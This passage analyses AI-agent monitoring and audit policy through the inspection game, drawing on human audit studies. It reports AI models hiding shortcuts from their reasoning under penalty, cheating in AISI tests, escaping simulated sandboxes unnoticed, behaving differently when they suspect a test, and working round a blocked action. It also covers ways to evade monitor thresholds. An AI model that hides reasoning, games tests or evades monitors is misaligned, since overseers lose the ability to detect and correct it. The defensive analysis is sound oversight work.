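Testers in the Claude Code study had the 13.6% rate overall and the 5% rate after 50 or more permission requests. If reviewers did as badly as the testers did after 50 requests, violations would still be worth committing even if a company had its reviewers read everything. Better reviewers, or fewer routine requests, might deter more violations than a larger review budget.

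A fixed threshold sets *a* to zero for every case below it, so the offender's payoff there is *g* no matter how large the penalty is.

Random audits avoid this problem but need severe penalties when the budget is small. If the company in the worked example spent all 1,000 daily reviews on random audits, and reviewers recognized 60% of violations, the penalty would have to be about 166 times the gain from a violation to deter it. Banning a free account is a far smaller penalty for someone who can open another in minutes.

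The formula also assumes that the company keeps its audit rate fixed, which may not be in its short-term interest. Suppose a review costs $1 and stopping a violation prevents $200 of harm. With d at 0.5, reviews pay for themselves only if at least 1% of cases are violations. If violations become rarer, the company saves money by reviewing less. Offenders notice and return, and in theory the violation rate settles at 1%. A harsher penalty wouldn't lower that rate, because the company would respond by reviewing less.

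A company can escape this cycle by committing to an audit rate and keeping to it after violations stop, even when the audits find nothing and someone proposes cutting them, as will probably happen.

### Spanish companies below a threshold

In Spain, a special unit of the tax agency monitors companies that report more than €6 million in annual revenue. *Under the Radar* (Almunia and Lopez-Rodriguez, 2018) found that companies bunched just below this threshold to avoid the stricter enforcement. The bunching was stronger in industries whose transactions leave more of a paper trail. This fits the inspection game, because extra monitoring threatens evaders more when examiners have evidence to find.

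Spanish companies knew the threshold and largely controlled the number they reported. People who misuse an AI agent usually know neither the monitor's cut-off nor the score an action will get, though they can learn something from which actions the system blocks, so bunching should be harder for them but still possible.

Bunching also leaves a trace that companies can look for. Suppose a monitor flags actions that score above 0.50, and the number of actions normally declines smoothly as scores rise. One week there are 900 actions between 0.44 and 0.46, 850 between 0.46 and 0.48, and 1,300 between 0.48 and 0.50, where the trend suggests about 800. The company can't tell which 500 are extra, but it knows which range to review. The cause may be innocent, such as a software update that makes agents repeat one kind of command. The absence of a bump is only weak evidence that no one is evading the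 monitor, because offenders who stay far below the threshold won't create one.

### Indonesian road projects

The best-known experimental evidence that audits deter corruption comes from *Monitoring Corruption* (Olken, 2007), which studied more than 600 village road projects in Indonesia. Before construction began, officials in randomly chosen villages learned that government auditors would definitely check their project. Elsewhere, the usual chance of an audit was about 4%. Engineers then independently estimated what each road should have cost and compared this with the village's reported spending.

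Certain audits reduced missing spending by about eight percentage points, from roughly 28% to 19%. That is a large effect, but almost a fifth of the money was still unaccounted for, even though officials knew the auditors were coming. Auditors mostly reported procedural faults, which are a weak basis for prosecution, so an audit did not necessarily lead to punishment. In the inspection game's terms, a rose to 100% while d × f stayed low.

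Some of the corruption also changed form. In the audited villages, more project jobs went to relatives of local officials. Hiring a relative doesn't make the road's reported cost differ from its actual cost, so an audit of costs is unlikely to find it. A company that tightens its review of one kind of agent action should check whether harm has moved to another kind.

In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues found that extra random inspections barely improved compliance. This can be reconciled with Olken's result. The regulator was no more likely to impose costly penalties on the plants that got the extra visits, and more inspections with unchanged penalties should have little effect if most violations already went unpunished. Adding a few visits to an average of a few is also a much smaller change than Olken's, which raised the chance of an audit from 4% to certainty.

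### Audit games

Offenders can choose among several targets, which makes it harder to decide where to audit. *Audit Games* (Blocki, Christin and colleagues, 2013) models an organization, such as a hospital, that has to inspect its own employees' use of personal records. The organization first chooses its inspection probabilities and a level of punishment, and the offender then picks the most attractive target. Punishment also harms the organization, so it can't set the level as high as it likes.

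A small example shows why the offender's choice matters. Suppose there are 1,000 cases each of types A and B, and an offender gains 1 from a violation in type A and 3 from a violation in type B. The penalty is 9. Reviewers have time for 700 cases and recognize half of the violations they see.

| Reviews of A / B | Offender's payoff from A | Offender's payoff from B |
|---|---|---|
| 350 / 350 | −0.75 | +0.90 |
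| 0 / 700 | +1.00 | −1.20 |
| 200 / 500 | 0 | 0 |

An equal split gives type A more reviews than it needs to deter violations and leaves type B with too few. A strict ranking by expected harm might put every review into B, the more valuable type, which would let the offender exploit A with no risk of review. Only the third plan leaves the offender with nothing to gain from either type.

Yan, Li and colleagues (2018) applied similar reasoning to alerts in *Get Your Workload in Order*. Database monitoring often produces far more alerts than an organization can investigate. In the model, the auditor chooses the order in which to investigate types of alert and caps the effort spent on each, knowing that attackers will respond. In the solutions, the auditor picks at random among several orders, because with one fixed order the last type would go unreviewed on every busy day, and an attacker could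 rely on that. In tests on credit card application data, the method did significantly better than policies that ignored attackers' responses.

These models are a better guide to the general form of a good policy than to exact audit rates, because they assume that offenders calculate well and that the auditor knows what each violation is worth to them. A company rarely knows whether either assumption holds, but it can still ask which type of case would most attract an offender under its current policy and move some reviews there.

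### Do penalties deter AI systems?

The inspection game is a reasonable model of people who misuse an AI system and of companies that might neglect their duties, but it is a much less certain model of the AI system itself.

A deployed model usually stays the same from one session to the next, so stopping it once has no lasting effect on it. Within a session, a blocked model may try something else, as OpenAI's coding agent did after the "Access is denied" error. Some models reason about consequences such as retraining, but it is unclear what would count as a penalty for them or how much it would influence their choices.

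Penalties have a much more direct effect during training. If a shortcut earns g in reward and loses f when the grader catches it, the formula above gives its average reward. Training tends to make the shortcut more common when that average is higher than the alternative's, whether or not the model fears the penalty.

But training can also change d, which the inspection game treats as fixed. Suppose a grader checks every answer and catches half of the shortcuts that a model discusses openly, but only 5% of those it doesn't mention. With g = 1 and f = 9, an open shortcut earns an average of −4 and an unmentioned one earns +0.5, so training would favor shortcuts that the model doesn't mention.

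Google observed a similar effect by accident. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by how often related terms appeared in the reasoning, fell by 61%, while signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start to 36.4% by the end.

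A monitor that only counted suspicious words would have shown a big improvement while the behavior got worse. The penalty probably caused the drop in mentions of shortcuts, because they stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning. The penalized run was small and didn't feed into any released model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere. At the end, the model still mentioned nearly two-thirds of its shortcuts, so reading its reasoning would have exposed most of them.

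Dragan and Popa give this result as a reason not to penalize what a model writes in its reasoning. The same caution applies to triage. If a company trains its agents to avoid the monitor's flags, they may learn to evade the monitor instead of behaving better. The company should keep at least one check, such as its random audits, out of the agents' training. The drawback is that the agents then can't learn directly from the mistakes those audits find.

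Reviewers also can't rely on agents to admit what they did. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested models for cheating, meaning pursuing a goal by unintended or unauthorized means, and found that every model attempted it. The models didn't reliably report the cheating when asked, and often left it out of their written reasoning. An auditor therefore has to examine the work itself.

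### Are AI systems becoming harder to monitor?

Recent tests by AISI suggest that several properties that make it possible to monitor AI systems are weakening (*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, December 2026). According to the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), some are weakening faster than the researchers expected.

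One of these properties is that hard problems require written reasoning, which a monitor can read. 凤凰网's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a news report on the findings, describes a test in which models solved mathematics problems without writing any steps. GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, while the best earlier model solved only six-minute problems. Newer models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, though they struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI has no figures on how often models leave content out without being told to.

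In another test, models tried to escape a simulated sandbox, an isolated environment that limits what they can do. The monitor saw their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped without triggering an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models.

AISI measured the 45% on a pre-release version with its safeguards switched off, and excluded the runs in which the model refused, which were 64% of all runs. If the model refused equally often in this sandbox, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of its runs there. The monitor detected nearly all the escapes that required the most complicated actions. AISI concludes that monitoring still works when misbehavior is hard to hide or takes long reasoning, but sees no sign that the trend will reverse by itself.

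A company that reviews only what its monitor flags has good reason not to treat an old flag rate as permanent. With each new model, the monitor may miss some of the harm it used to catch, even if nobody outside the company has learned anything.

### Models that suspect a test

Planted cases reveal a blind spot only if the agent behaves in the test as it would in ordinary work. 凤凰网 reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading it. OpenAI has acknowledged that awareness of being evaluated has already influenced alignment test results.

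The 96% figure is hard to interpret on its own. If Mythos 5.2 suspected a test just as often in real work, and behaved well whenever it did, its suspicion would work much like a high audit rate. The danger is a model that can tell tests from real work and behaves worse when it concludes it is not being tested.

Research is mixed on how agents' behavior changes when they suspect they are being tested. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in safety tests and in similar real situations, where an agent met a warning, a restriction or an obstacle. All six did worse in the tests. Telling the agents that they were being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling them what the test measured substantially improved their results if the description was correct and substantially worsened them if it was wrong.

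*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports a small experiment in which two Claude models were given a task designed to tempt them into cheating. Adding a line that described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behavior reduced Fable 5.2's cheating from 34% to 7%, but the older Fable 5.1's only from 57% to 53%. If 34% were Fable 5.2's ordinary rate, a test that it recognized as a test would understate its cheating almost fivefold.

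The two studies are easier to reconcile than they first appear, because the added line told the model that the benchmark measured behavior, which hinted at the test's purpose as well as its existence. But peralice calls the findings tentative, and the line was a more obvious clue than most tests would contain.

*Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) notes that in 43% of Anthropic's audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, the model's internal activity linked awareness of a test to a concrete choice, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. According to cheema, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of whether this awareness made the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Without such an estimate, nobody can correct the test results for the effect of awareness.

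More realistic tests may help. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* proposes testing new models on real past conversations, with identifying details removed, so that the models have fewer signs of a test to detect.

Random audits of real work avoid most of the problem because a reviewer can choose the case after the agent has finished, so nothing in the session distinguishes an audited action from any other. But audits cover only situations that arise in real work. If an agent would misuse access to customer records but rarely gets that access, a planted test is likely to reveal this sooner than an audit, provided the agent doesn't recognize the test.

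Announcing audits has different effects on people and models. Audits could deter the Indonesian officials only if they knew about them. When OpenAI told its agents that a monitor was watching, they wrote noticeably less reasoning, according to 凤凰网. This leaves reviewers with less evidence, though the agents weren't necessarily trying to hide something.

### Defenses and their costs

Setting a minimum audit probability for every case means that a, the chance of an audit, is never zero. A low minimum won't deter much by itself. In the worked example, if the company audits 100 of its 99,000 unflagged actions a day and reviewers recognize 60% of the harmful ones they review, a single violation has about a 0.06% chance of detection.

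A low minimum is much more effective against someone who exploits a gap repeatedly. After 1,000 violations, the chance that an audit has caught at least one is about 45%, and after 5,000 it is 95%. Finding one can lead reviewers to the rest. For harm that is disastrous the first time, the company needs to set a to 100% by holding certain actions for human approval, whatever score the monitor gives them. This is feasible only if such actions are rare.

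Unpredictable selection prevents offenders from working around the audits. Reviewing every thousandth action may be good enough for an estimate, but anyone who discovers the pattern knows which 999 won't be reviewed. The company should draw cases at random, preferably after the actions have happened. It can also replace a sharp score threshold with a review rate that falls gradually as the score falls. This leaves fewer reviews for suspicious cases, so the rate shouldn't fall more gradually than necessary.

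Limiting how much review each source can use protects the reviewers. In Turan's flooding simulation, a long enough run of harmless requests wore down the reviewer under both policies. If a single account could fill at most 20 of the day's 1,000 review places, it could no longer take up all the reviewers' attention. Once an account reaches its limit, the system should delay its further risky actions, because letting them through without review would create a new blind spot.

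Such limits inconvenience honest heavy users, and an offender can spread the work over several accounts. They therefore work only as well as the company can link those accounts, which OpenAI failed to do in time in the Tumbler Ridge case. Claude Code's auto mode similarly limits failed attempts by returning control to the user after repeated blocks, which restricts how long an agent can search for something the monitor will allow.

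Keeping thresholds secret makes bunching harder, but the secrecy is hard to maintain because people can learn from repeated blocks and employees can leak the thresholds. Secrecy also makes the company less accountable. Users can't properly contest a decision if they don't know the rule behind it, and outsiders can't judge whether a threshold neglects some group or kind of harm. People can criticize OpenAI's threshold for contacting the police partly because the company disclosed what it was.

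Some parts of a policy need less secrecy than others. A company can publish its minimum audit rate, since knowing that 1% of cases are audited doesn't reveal which ones. It can share its exact thresholds in confidence with a regulator or an independent auditor and change them from time to time. If the policy would fail once the thresholds became public, the company probably reviews too few cases below them.
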